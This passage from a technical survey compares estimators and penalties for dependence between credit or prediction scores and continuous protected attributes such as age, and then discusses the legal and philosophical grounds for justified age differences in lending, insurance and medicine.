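3. The model can do this by removing dependence, or by turning it into a form that the estimator misses, which increases the shortfall.
4. The penalty falls by the same amount in either case.
5. A low estimate after training is therefore compatible with a high level of true dependence.

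The unequal-spread model shows that the third step, which is the crucial one, is possible. Suppose the lender's original model gives older applicants lower scores on average, and the estimator is a logistic regression on the score. If training leads to the unequal-spread model, the two groups have the same average score, so the best logistic curve is flat and the estimate is zero, while the true value is 0.38 nats. Gupta and colleagues point out that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

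For the same reason, the estimates can put two models in the wrong order. If the estimate is 0.05 nats for one model and 0.10 for another, the true values could be 0.40 and 0.12.

A flexible estimator with plenty of data is unlikely to miss much dependence between a single score and a single age. The risk is greater when the penalty applies to a representation made up of hundreds of numbers. Lower bounds are still useful for proving that a model is unfair, because strong dependence found in a large set of new data is almost certainly real. On the data used to fit the estimator, overfitting can push the estimate above the true value, in which case it is no longer a lower bound.

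### Upper bounds and direct estimates

The natural response is to penalise an upper bound on the mutual information, since the mutual information must be low if the bound is. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) both list four upper bounds that can be computed in practice, all subject to conditions.

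*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) gives the safest bound. A representation cannot contain more information about age than it contains about age and all the features together, so the method limits that total. The bound always holds, but it requires adding random noise to the representation, and it penalises useful information along with information about age. Suppose the representation is a single, normally distributed number. To certify that no decision rule has a gap above 10 percentage points between two groups of equal size, the bound must be below 0.005 nats. The features could then explain only about 1% of the variation in the representation, making it nearly useless for prediction.

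The same paper has a second bound that relies on an adversary. This bound holds only if the adversary is close to optimal. A weak adversary makes it too low, which is the same problem that lower bounds have.

Gupta and colleagues split the quantity they want into two parts:

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S).

The first part is the information that the representation Z contains about the features X. The second is the information that Z still contains about X among people with the same attribute value. Overestimating the first and underestimating the second gives an upper bound on the difference. But estimating the second part requires several people with the same attribute value. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is easy when the attribute has few values, whereas the lender often has only one applicant of each exact age. In their experiments, they usually double the weight on the second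 part because this works better, but the quantity they minimise is then no longer an upper bound. The 2023 review likewise concludes that the bound doesn't hold as they use it.

Elhabebe and colleagues prefer a bound called CLUB. For each applicant, it takes the log probability of her actual age given her score and subtracts the average log probability, given that score, of all applicants' ages. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) states that the true distribution of the attribute at each value of the other variable must be known for this to be an upper bound. In practice, that paper fits a normal distribution instead. If the lender did the same with a fixed spread, its estimate for the U-shaped model would be zero because the average age is 54 at every score, even though the true mutual information is infinite.

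Direct estimation avoids both bounds and auxiliary models. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) computes the average prediction for each group and outcome and puts these averages into the formula for conditional mutual information. The method is simple, works as a training penalty and has guarantees for finite samples, but it is meant only for categories. According to the paper, density estimates for continuous variables get rapidly worse as the number of dimensions grows, and stable estimators are still a subject of research. The lender could apply the method to age bands. However, grouping ages can only remove information, so even a perfect estimate for the bands would be a lower bound on the dependence between score and exact age.

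### How far estimators disagree

Almajed and colleagues compared 22 models using a two-valued attribute, and their results show the size of the problem in practice. Their three datasets contain about 20,000 law students, 2,000 communities and 1,300 insurance customers. They measured fairness by the average density ratio, which they estimated with classifiers, least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which fits the ratio directly, and uLSIF, a variant with an adjustable setting α. The table shows rank correlations between the fairness values from different estimators.

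| Estimators compared | Law school | Crimes | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian kernel and polynomial kernel | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.67 |
| Logistic regression and LSIF | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression and uLSIF (α = 1) | −0.44 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| LSIF and uLSIF (α = 0.5) | 0.46 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

With 22 models, a correlation between about −0.42 and 0.42 could easily be due to chance. Most of these pairs therefore show no detectable agreement, and three show a real tendency to reverse the order. The correlations are also unstable. The study reports the one between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel on Crimes as −0.35 in one place and −0.65 in another.

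Extreme ratios are part of the explanation. With groups of equal size, a predicted probability of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999, and 0.9999 gives 9,999. For one model on Crimes, the classifier assigned probabilities above 0.999 to 112 communities, and the average ratio was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 lowered the average to 46.17, a cap of 0.99 lowered it to 8.19, and a cap of 0.9 to 0.94. The true average cannot be below 1, so the last cap is too strict, but the data don't show which of the others is right. Mutual information uses the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithms of 999 and 9,999 are 6.9 and 9.2, so it should be less sensitive to these cases than the average ratio, although the study did not test this.

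Almajed and colleagues also simulated 40 datasets with known correct answers. In each, the two groups' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, and the distance between the curves grew from one dataset to the next. In the ten datasets with the largest distances, the estimates' rank correlation with the correct values was 0.96 for logistic regression, 0.85 for the Gaussian kernel and −0.21 for the polynomial kernel. But this test favors logistic regression, because the logarithm of the ratio between two such curves is a straight line. The same estimator would miss a difference in spread.

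In these ten datasets, capping probabilities at 0.99 raised the correlation between the two kernel methods from −0.35 to 0.95. On the real data, the correlations stayed at −0.58 for Crimes and −0.67 for insurance. The researchers conclude that extreme probabilities are not the only cause of the disagreement.

A claim that one model is fairer than another therefore means little if it relies on an estimated density ratio without specifying the estimator and any cap. The claim deserves more trust if the models' order stays the same under several estimators. If the order changes, the auditor could plot the groups' score distributions or compare their approval rates at the cut-offs the lender might use. Estimators seem unlikely to agree better for continuous attributes, where data at each value are scarcer.

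### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty that doesn't divide one density by another at each score. If p and q are the densities of scores in two groups, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is

D(p; q) = −log( (∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²) ).

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it doesn't depend on which group comes first. For the unequal-spread model it is log 4, or about 1.39.

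The estimator uses the similarity between pairs of scores, given by a kernel function that is largest when two scores are equal and shrinks as they move apart. Let A be the average similarity within the first group, B the average within the second, and C the average between members of different groups. The estimate is

log A + log B − 2 log C.

If the groups have the same distribution of scores, members of different groups are as similar to each other as members of the same group, and the estimate is close to zero.

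Liu and colleagues claim that the estimator assumes no particular shape for the distributions and that normalisation makes it less sensitive to differences in scale and to extreme scores. They also prove that, for normal distributions, the divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio on which mutual information is based. They describe this as a tighter bound.

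That last claim is weak. The proof uses a formula that gives half the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence as defined in the paper. With the full definition, the inequality can fail. For example, if two groups have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 5 and 10 and means 30 points apart, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 7.4, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the first group to the second is 4.8. Even if the inequality held, the smaller penalty would not be stricter, because a low Kullback-Leibler divergence would guarantee a low Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse.

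Liu and colleagues compared four penalties on the Adult dataset, using the same data split, network, training procedure and method of choosing the penalty weight for each. The parity gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of men and women that the model predicts to be high earners. The opportunity gap is the same difference among actual high earners.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
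|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| HGR, neural estimate | 80.1% | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Mutual information (Prejudice Remover) | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

They conclude that the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is the best overall. It had the highest accuracy of the four penalties and by far the smallest opportunity gap, but the mutual-information penalty did best on demographic parity, which all four aim at. In their main experiments, which tested gender and race on four tabular datasets, the mutual-information penalty had the smallest parity gap in four of the eight cases and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty had the smallest in the other four. The table shows each penalty at only one weight, so some of the differences may reflect how strongly each was applied.

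The results depend heavily on the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In a separate test on Adult, bandwidths of 0.5 and 1 gave parity gaps of 4.3 and 3.4 points, but accuracy was only 24.8%. This is the share of high earners in the data, so a model that labelled everyone a high earner would do as well. At bandwidths of 5 to 20, accuracy was between 82% and 86%, but the parity gap was between 16 and 22 points, no better than without the penalty. Liu and colleagues recommend a bandwidth of about 10, where the gap was 20.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.4 points in their main result. In another of their tests, the same kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gave an accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 24.8% here. Until someone explains these differences, the penalty's advantage on Adult is uncertain.

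This comparison used gender, recorded as two values, as the protected attribute, so it provides no direct evidence about age or income. The definition also compares one group with another, which the lender cannot do without binning. Liu and colleagues suggest a version for several attributes that compares the joint distribution of predictions and attributes with the one expected under independence. In principle, that version would work for a continuous attribute, but they tested it only on categorical ones.

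## Kernel and distance measures of dependence

Another family of measures compares applicants in pairs, so it needs neither a search over transformations nor a ratio of densities. If scores are independent of age, two applicants who are close in age should be no closer in score than any other two. The best-known of these measures are the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which uses similarities, and distance covariance, which uses distances.

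HSIC requires a kernel for ages, k, and a kernel for scores, l, to measure similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ:

k(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / 2σ²).

Draw three applicants at random, with ages S, S′ and S″ and scores Ŷ, Ŷ′ and Ŷ″. Then

HSIC = E[k(S, S′) l(Ŷ, Ŷ′)] + E[k(S, S′)] × E[l(Ŷ, Ŷ′)] − 2E[k(S, S′) l(Ŷ, Ŷ″)].

The first term is large when people of similar age also have similar scores. Under independence, each of the three expressions equals the average age similarity times the average score similarity, so the total is zero.

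To estimate HSIC, the lender fills one n × n table with the age similarities of all pairs and another with their score similarities. It centres each table by subtracting the row mean and the column mean from every entry and adding back the overall mean. If K̃ and L̃ are the centred tables, the estimate that Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, use for training classifiers is

HSIC ≈ Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / (n − 1)².

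### Characteristic kernels

Independence makes HSIC zero for any kernels, but whether zero HSIC implies independence depends on the kernels the lender picks. With the linear kernels k(s, s′) = s × s′ and l(y, y′) = y × y′, HSIC is the square of the ordinary covariance, so it is zero for the U-shaped model.

A kernel assigns every distribution a profile, which gives, for each point x, the average similarity between x and a random draw from the distribution. For the linear kernel, the profile at x is x times the mean, so any two distributions with the same mean have the same profile. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different profiles, and the Gaussian kernel has this property.

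HSIC is the squared distance between the profile of the actual joint distribution of age and score and the profile of the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. With Gaussian kernels, this distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same, meaning that age and score are independent.

### Distance covariance

Distance covariance has no kernel to choose. Its definition uses characteristic functions such as φ(t) = E[exp(itŶ)], which determine a distribution completely. (Despite the name, they have nothing to do with characteristic kernels.) Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, give a general definition, which for one age and one score becomes

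V² = (1/π²) ∫∫ |φ(t, u) − φ_Ŷ(t) φ_S(u)|² / (t²u²) dt du.

Here φ(t, u) is the joint characteristic function of score and age. It equals the product of their individual characteristic functions exactly when score and age are independent, so V² is zero only in that case.

The estimate avoids the integral. The lender tabulates the distances |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| and |Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ|, centres both tables as before to get A and B, and computes

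V² ≈ Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / n².

The sum is the one that HSIC would contain if similarity were minus the distance.

Suppose four applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 score 70, 50, 50 and 70. The ordinary correlation is zero. The age distances from the first applicant are 0, 10, 20 and 30, with a mean of 15. The row means for the other three are 10, 10 and 15, and the overall mean is 12.5. The centred age table is:

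| Age | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −17.5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 40 | −2.5 | −7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| 60 | 12.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | −17.5 |

Every row of the score table has a mean of 10, so the centred entries are −10 for equal scores and +10 for different ones. In the first row, the products are 175, −25, 75 and −125, which add up to 100. The products in each of the other rows also add up to 100, so V² is 400/16 = 25. If instead two applicants were 30 and two were 60, and at each age one scored 50 and the other 70, V² would be zero.

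Like GDP, distance covariance depends on scale. If the lender moves every score halfway towards the overall mean, V² falls by half.

### Penalties

Huang and Liu add the sample distance covariance to the training loss with a weight λ. After each pass through the data, they increase λ by a fixed multiple of the average distance covariance in the batches. The sample distance covariance is never negative, so λ can only rise, and it keeps rising as long as any dependence remains, including the chance dependence found in every batch. The final trade-off between accuracy and fairness therefore depends partly on when training stops.

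They tested the penalty on two collections of face photographs. On CelebA, the networks predicted whether annotators had labelled a face attractive or its hair wavy, and on UTKFace they predicted an age category. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the parity gap, both in percent. The parity gap is the average difference between groups in the share of positive predictions. The HGR column gives results for the penalty of Mary and colleagues.

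| Task and protected attribute | No penalty | Distance covariance | HGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, gender | 82.2 / 39.7 | 80.6 / 24.1 | 80.4 / 24.7 |
| Attractive, young or not | 82.1 / 46.1 | 78.8 / 34.4 | 78.8 / 31.9 |
| Wavy hair, gender | 83.1 / 31.0 | 81.8 / 17.7 | 80.1 / 17.2 |
| Age category, gender | 80.8 / 18.9 | 81.4 / 12.1 | 82.0 / 16.7 |
| Age category, race | 82.2 / 25.7 | 78.1 / 9.9 | 80.5 / 20.1 |

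The two penalties did about equally well on CelebA. On UTKFace, distance covariance left smaller gaps than HGR but gave somewhat lower accuracy. All the protected attributes were categorical, so the experiments don't test the measure on continuous attributes, which is what the lender would want it for. Huang and Liu leave regression with continuous attributes to future work. They also propose a conditional version of the penalty, aimed at separation.

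### Several attributes at once

Pairwise measures extend easily to several protected attributes, because the distance or similarity between two people can include age, sex and income together. This matters because a model can be fair on each attribute but unfair on their combination. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women as applicants, and approves only the young men and older women. The approval rate is 50% for each sex and each age group, yet age and sex together determine every decision.

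Liu, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes*, designed a measure called FairCOCCO for this purpose. It relates to HSIC roughly as correlation relates to covariance. If G is the centred similarity table for one variable and I is the identity matrix, they first compute

R = G(G + εnI)⁻¹, with ε = 0.0001.

This step evens out the strength of the different patterns in the table, so that broad trends no longer dominate. With one such matrix for the predictions and another for the attributes, the score is

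FairCOCCO = tr(R_Ŷ R_S) / (‖R_Ŷ‖ × ‖R_S‖),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. The training penalty is the numerator alone.

The table shows results for demographic parity on two datasets. In Crimes, the protected attributes are the shares of four ethnic groups in each community. The other dataset covers 649 school students, with age and sex as protected attributes and the final grade as the outcome. The methods used for comparison had a separate penalty for each attribute.

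| Penalty | Crimes: squared error | Crimes: FairCOCCO | Students: squared error | Students: FairCOCCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| HGR bound (Mary and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information (Steinberg and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| FairCOCCO | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Protecting four ethnic shares at once more than doubled the error on Crimes under every penalty. In a parallel experiment on separation, FairCOCCO raised the error from 0.22 to 0.63. FairCOCCO had the best figures on Crimes, but the comparison used the measure FairCOCCO minimises.

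For separation, Liu and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't use their own score. It is the gap in predictions between people above and below the median of an attribute who have the same outcome. For the share of Black residents on Crimes, FairCOCCO reduced this gap from 0.25 to 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both rival methods reduced it to 0.10, and FairCOCCO's advantage over them could be due to chance.

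On a census dataset of 299,285 people, the gap for age fell from 0.24 to 0.01, compared with 0.12 and 0.18 for the competing methods, while accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. These figures are less impressive than they look because about 94% of the people in the dataset earn less than the threshold, so a model that labelled nobody a high earner would be just as accurate and have no gap.

### Projection

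A lender can repeatedly find the direction in the data that best predicts age and remove it, instead of penalising dependence. This procedure, called iterative null-space projection, removes only straight-line relationships when it uses linear regression on the features. Störck and colleagues extended it to kernel methods, which can represent curved relationships.

A kernel method such as support vector regression predicts from similarities between applicants. Its kernel implicitly places every applicant at a point in a space with many dimensions, in which straight directions correspond to curved functions of the original features. The algorithm removes directions from that space without ever computing the points:

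1. Compute the table K of similarities between the features of all pairs of applicants.
2. Use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to predict age in the kernel's space. Let uᵢ be the fitted age of applicant i, and w the vector of weights.
3. Replace each entry Kᵢⱼ by Kᵢⱼ − uᵢuⱼ/‖w‖².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new table, m times in all.
5. Train any kernel method on the final table.

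Suppose the lender records ages as differences from the average. Step 3 then makes two applicants less similar if both have features that suggest they are old, and more similar if one seems old and the other young. The lender applies the same transformation to a new applicant's similarities to the training applicants, so it doesn't need to know her age. The number of repetitions, m, serves the same purpose as the penalty weight. On Crimes, a larger ridge penalty made each step remove more and reduce accuracy further, so Störck and colleagues suggest a small one.

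The procedure can miss the same dependence as an adversary that only predicts age. If a feature measures only how far an applicant is from 54, and ages are spread evenly around 54, the regression removes nothing, and a model that uses this feature can reproduce the U-shaped scores. The algorithm accepts several protected attributes, so the lender could protect both age and its square. On Crimes, Störck and colleagues protected the shares of both Black and white residents. This gave slightly better trade-offs between error and dependence on the white share than protecting the Black share alone.

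In the main experiments, they combined the projection with support vector regression and with kernel ridge regression. They compared both with the neural network of Mary and colleagues and with a 2017 method by Pérez-Suay and colleagues, which adds an HSIC penalty to kernel ridge regression. They judged fairness by HGR, GDP and a pairwise measure:

- On Crimes, the HSIC penalty and the neural network reached lower HGR under strong fairness settings. Projection with support vector regression was slightly better under weak ones.
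- On census data from Montana, with income as the outcome and age protected, projection with support vector regression generally did best. With kernel ridge regression, however, projection did worse than the HSIC penalty.
- On commuting times in Montana, again protecting age, most methods were no more accurate than predicting the average for everyone. Projection with support vector regression was the exception.

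The advantage may come from support vector regression more than from the projection. When the projection and the HSIC penalty both used kernel ridge regression on the income data, the penalty performed better. The accuracy measure, average absolute error, also favours support vector regression because ridge regression minimises squared error.

There is better evidence that the kernel version improves on linear projection. Störck and colleagues applied each method to the income data before fitting the same type of support vector regression. Past a certain point, further steps of linear projection increased the error without making the predictions fairer, even after 200 steps. The kernel version continued to reduce dependence, most clearly as measured by HGR and the pairwise measure.

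### Fair representations and EIPM

A lender may want to prepare its data once and let several teams build models on it. Kong and colleagues train an encoder network to turn the features X into a representation Z whose distribution is nearly the same at every age. Equal averages of Z wouldn't be enough, because a later model could still use differences in spread.

Their measure starts from a class 𝒱 of test functions of Z. The integral probability metric (IPM) at age s is the largest difference that any of these functions shows between people of that age and everyone:

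IPM(s) = sup |E[v(Z) | S = s] − E[v(Z)]|, over all v in 𝒱.

EIPM is the average of IPM(S) over the population, E[IPM(S)]. If 𝒱 contained only the lender's scoring model, EIPM would be the GDP of the scores.

This explains why a low EIPM protects every later predictor in a suitable class. Suppose a team builds a model f on Z.

1. If f is in 𝒱, then at each age the gap between its average prediction and the overall mean is at most IPM(s), because IPM(s) is the largest gap for any function in 𝒱.
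2. Averaging over ages gives GDP(f) ≤ EIPM.
3. If f isn't in 𝒱 but some function in 𝒱 is always within κ of it, replacing one by the other changes each of the two averages by at most κ. Then GDP(f) ≤ EIPM + 2κ.

A large class 𝒱 protects against more models but makes the supremum harder to compute, and the estimator needs it separately for every applicant. Kong and colleagues therefore choose the functions whose norm, a measure of size and roughness defined by a kernel κ(z, z′), is at most 1. For this class the IPM is called the maximum mean discrepancy and has a closed form. If U and U′ are representations of random people aged s, and T and T′ of random people of any age,

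IPM(s)² = E[κ(U, U′)] + E[κ(T, T′)] − 2E[κ(U, T)].

To estimate this at applicant i's age, kernel smoothing gives the other applicants weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Let aᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ − 1/(n − 1), which is positive for people near applicant i in age and negative for those far away. Then

EIPM ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ √( Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼ aᵢₖ κ(Zⱼ, Zₖ) ),

where j and k run over everyone except i. The formula smooths over age but not over Z, so the representation can have many dimensions.

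The bound on GDP scales with the norm of the later model f. If EIPM is 0.02 and the norm of f is 5, GDP is at most 0.1. With a Gaussian kernel, functions of small norm are very smooth, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for smooth predictors. An approval rule jumps from 0 to 1 at its cut-off, and any smooth function that approximates it closely has a large norm. The bound therefore barely constrains approval rates, which may be what the lender most needs to control.

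### How well FREM works

The training method, FREM, trains the encoder and a predictor together to minimise prediction loss plus λ times the estimated EIPM. In the experiments on Adult and Crimes, the encoder produced 50 numbers per person and the predictor was linear. Kong and colleagues averaged results over five random train-test splits. In the table, HGR is estimated with the density method and mutual information (MI) with a nearest-neighbour method. The adversary predicts the protected attribute from the representation.

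| Training method | Crimes: average error | Crimes: HGR | Crimes: MI | Adult: accuracy | Adult: MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.096 | 0.569 | 0.346 | 84.7% | 0.396 |
| GDP penalty | 0.164 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 82.6% | 0.194 |
| HGR penalty | 0.153 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 75.7% | 0.192 |
| Adversary | 0.149 | 0.384 | 0.226 | 82.7% | 0.388 |
| FREM | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.022 | 82.7% | 0.175 |

FREM matched or beat the other penalised methods on every figure. This result is more convincing than most comparisons in the field, because FREM minimises neither HGR nor mutual information. The adversary's poor results fit the earlier objection that a model can defeat an adversary without making its predictions independent of age.

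The mutual information figures in the table are uncertain. When Kong and colleagues resampled the Crimes test data 1,000 times, the order of the two methods did not change, but the estimates averaged 0.076 for FREM and 0.152 for the GDP penalty, well above the values in the table. Resampling repeats some records, which can inflate nearest-neighbour estimates of dependence.

FREM did well even though a penalty on the representation is stricter than one on the predictions. Kong and colleagues found that the GDP penalty gave a lower loss than FREM on the training data but a higher loss on the test data. They conclude that the GDP penalty led to overfitting and that FREM's constraint helped prevent it. On the two Pokec social network samples, they saw no sign of overfitting, and FREM was only about as good as the GDP and HGR penalties.

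They also compared FREM with methods that first divide the attribute into groups. With two groups, dependence on age in the Adult data stopped falling at a certain point, however strong the penalty. Adding groups helped only up to about ten on Adult and three on Crimes, and FREM still did better.

Störck and colleagues, however, found that the 2017 method with the HSIC penalty outperformed FREM on their three datasets. They fixed the age bandwidth at 0.05 for all three, whereas Kong and colleagues chose it on validation data, so poor tuning may explain part of the difference. Kernel ridge regression may also suit small datasets better than a neural network.

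FAIRSPLIT also works on the representation, but it divides the coordinates into two sets and gives only one to the classifier. It keeps a coordinate for prediction if its values vary less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same protected group. During training, an HSIC penalty reduces the retained coordinates' dependence on the protected attribute, and a second HSIC term increases the discarded coordinates' dependence on it. The sorting rule requires groups, so the lender would have to bin ages.

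### Bandwidths and units

The main objection to kernel measures is that their values depend on the kernel and mean little by themselves. For the four applicants, HSIC with Gaussian kernels is 0.109 when the bandwidths are 10 years and 10 points. With bandwidths of 100 it falls to 0.0000013, because a kernel that wide is nearly linear over the range of the data, and the applicants' ages and scores have no linear dependence. With bandwidths of 1 it rises to 0.222, but the kernel then treats each age as similar only to itself, so any reassignment of the four scores gives the same value.

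The choice of kernel and bandwidth matters less for a penalty than for a tolerance, because the lender can adjust λ to compensate. FREM gave similar trade-offs with three kernels and with bandwidths between 0.8 and 1.5 for the representation. Shkabrii and colleagues also report stable trade-offs across smooth kernels and a range of bandwidths. But a tolerance, such as a rule that HSIC must stay below 0.01, has no meaning until someone fixes the kernels and their bandwidths.

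With linear kernels, the lender can convert HSIC into a gap in average scores between groups. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and two 0-or-1 variables record which of two groups an applicant belongs to. If p is one group's share and D is the difference in average scores, HSIC is 2(p(1 − p)D)². For groups of equal size, an HSIC tolerance of 0.01 then allows a gap of 28 percentage points. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the gap is at most a constant times the square root of HSIC. The constant can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share, so the guarantee weakens as that group shrinks. HSIC with linear kernels also compares only averages. In training, FAIRSPLIT uses a Gaussian kernel, to which this bound does not directly apply.

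Another approach is to normalise the score. Liu and colleagues scale it to lie between 0 and 1, and they set each bandwidth to the median distance between pairs, so that recording age in days instead of years doesn't change the result. They also cite a proof that, with unlimited data and a rich enough kernel, the numerator of their score approaches χ², which doesn't depend on the kernel and is the quantity that Mary and colleagues penalise.

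For a continuous variable, however, the denominator increases without bound as ε shrinks and the sample grows. The scaled score therefore still depends on technical choices, and its intermediate values are hard to interpret. For the four applicants it is about 0.58, although age determines their scores exactly and HGR is 1. It is also about 0.58 for every other way of assigning the same scores to them.

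A permutation test, which Liu and colleagues also propose, compares the value with those that would arise by chance. The lender shuffles the scores among the applicants many times, recomputes the measure each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original. The four applicants' scores have six possible arrangements. Distance covariance is 75 for two of them and 25 for the other four, so the original value of 25 is the lowest possible and gives no evidence of dependence. With ten applicants at each of the four points, distance covariance would still be 25, but the average over shuffles would be about 3.2, and fewer than one shuffle in a hundred would reach 25.

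The test can detect dependence without requiring us to interpret the units, but it doesn't show whether the dependence is large enough to matter. Among a million applicants whose scores have a standard deviation of 15, a difference of a tenth of a point between the younger and older halves would be statistically significant.

The lender can judge how large a dependence value is by computing the same measure for a disparity it understands. If it codes the two age groups as 0 and 1, the unequal-spread model has a distance covariance of 0.94. Two groups whose scores are each spread evenly over 80 points would have the same distance covariance if their averages were 18 points apart.

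## Differences that may be justified

The measures described so far show how strongly scores depend on age, but not whether the dependence is unfair. The case for demanding full independence rests on three premises:

1. A lender should not treat people worse because of a protected attribute, whether its model uses the attribute directly or through proxies.
2. If scores depend on age, people of some ages get worse treatment than others.
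3. No acceptable reason explains the difference.

If all three premises are true, scores should be independent of age. The second is usually true when people want high scores. The third is the most doubtful, because age can affect the outcome the model predicts. The first is also less obvious for age than for race or sex, because everyone who lives long enough passes through many ages.

### Credit

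American law does not require lending decisions to be fully independent of age. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use age as a predictor, as long as it doesn't count age against applicants who are 62 or older (*§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). If a lender gives 5 points to applicants under 30 and 12 points to those aged 30 to 61, it must give at least 12 to everyone aged 62 or over, and it may give them more, such as 20. Independence would forbid both the lower score for the youngest applicants and the bonus for the oldest.

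The rules are stricter when a person, rather than a formula, judges the application. A loan officer may consider age only to assess another factor relevant to repayment. For example, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down, because the loan could outlast her and selling the home might cost more than her share of it is worth. She might still qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter loan.

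Indirect effects, such as low scores for retired people whose incomes have fallen, are a separate matter. Until 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate-impact liability, which Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* as a ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Even this rule did not require independence, since a lender could defend a disparity by justifying the practice that caused it.

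The CFPB removed the rule effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they act as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intent to favour or harm a protected group. In October 2026 two organisations sued to restore the earlier protections. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

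European law also treats age differently from other attributes. According to the overview by Regoli and colleagues, the EU's anti-discrimination directives cover age only at work, while those on goods and services cover race and gender. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers age more widely. But Goosey explains in a doctoral thesis on the Act that it permits direct or indirect differences in treatment by age if they are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim or fall under a specific exception.

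### Insurance and medicine

The link between age and risk is especially strong in life insurance. Suppose that each year one in 1,000 customers aged 30 dies and ten in 1,000 customers aged 65 die, and that each policy pays €100,000. The expected yearly cost is then €100 for a 30-year-old and €1,000 for a 65-year-old. With equal numbers of each, a price independent of age would have to be €550 to cover claims. Many younger customers would then cancel, and the price for those who remained would rise towards €1,000.

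Other kinds of insurance may depend much less on age. When Grari and colleagues reduced the dependence of motor insurance predictions on the driver's age, for instance, the prediction error rose only slightly. An insurer that defends an age difference should therefore show how much accuracy it would lose by removing that difference.

In medicine, independence can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose 5% of 40-year-olds and 25% of 75-year-olds have a heart condition, and a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a scan. Independence requires the hospital to scan the same share of patients at each age. If that share is 15%, even a perfect model misses 10 of the 25 sick patients in every hundred 75-year-olds, and the hospital scans 10 healthy people in every hundred 40-year-olds.

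Rationing treatment is a harder problem, because need is no longer the only consideration. *Social injustice*, a chapter on philosophical approaches to age, contrasts giving priority to those in greatest need now with giving everyone an equal opportunity to have their needs met over their whole lives. The second principle can favour a young patient over an old one with the same need.

### Whole lives or single moments

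The second principle is part of a wider argument about complete lives. If a lender always gives 25-year-olds 10 points fewer than 50-year-olds, everyone who reaches 50 will have had both the disadvantage at 25 and the advantage at 50. *Age, Time, and Discrimination* makes the related point that any rule based on age affects our past, present or future selves.

*Longevity and Age-Group Justice* (2023) attributes to the philosopher Bidadanure the view that inequalities at a particular moment are objectionable when they add up to inequalities between entire lives. In *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, Gosseries (2014) argues that no single justification explains why age is special. He combines complete-life neutrality with other considerations, including the reliability of age as a proxy for other characteristics.

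The argument depends on people living through the same ages under the same rules. *Longevity and Age-Group Justice* objects that we cannot discuss age without considering how long people live. Someone who dies at 60 never receives an advantage reserved for 70-year-olds. Scoring models also change much faster than people age. If a lender introduces a model this year that favours 40-year-olds, today's 70-year-olds never benefited from it.

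Another objection is that fair treatment matters at every moment, whatever happens over a lifetime. *The Unequal Right to Age Equality* defends a "Dignified Lives Approach", which requires equal concern and respect at any given time and includes a principle of individual assessment. On this view, getting a loan at 40 doesn't make up for being unfairly refused one at 70.

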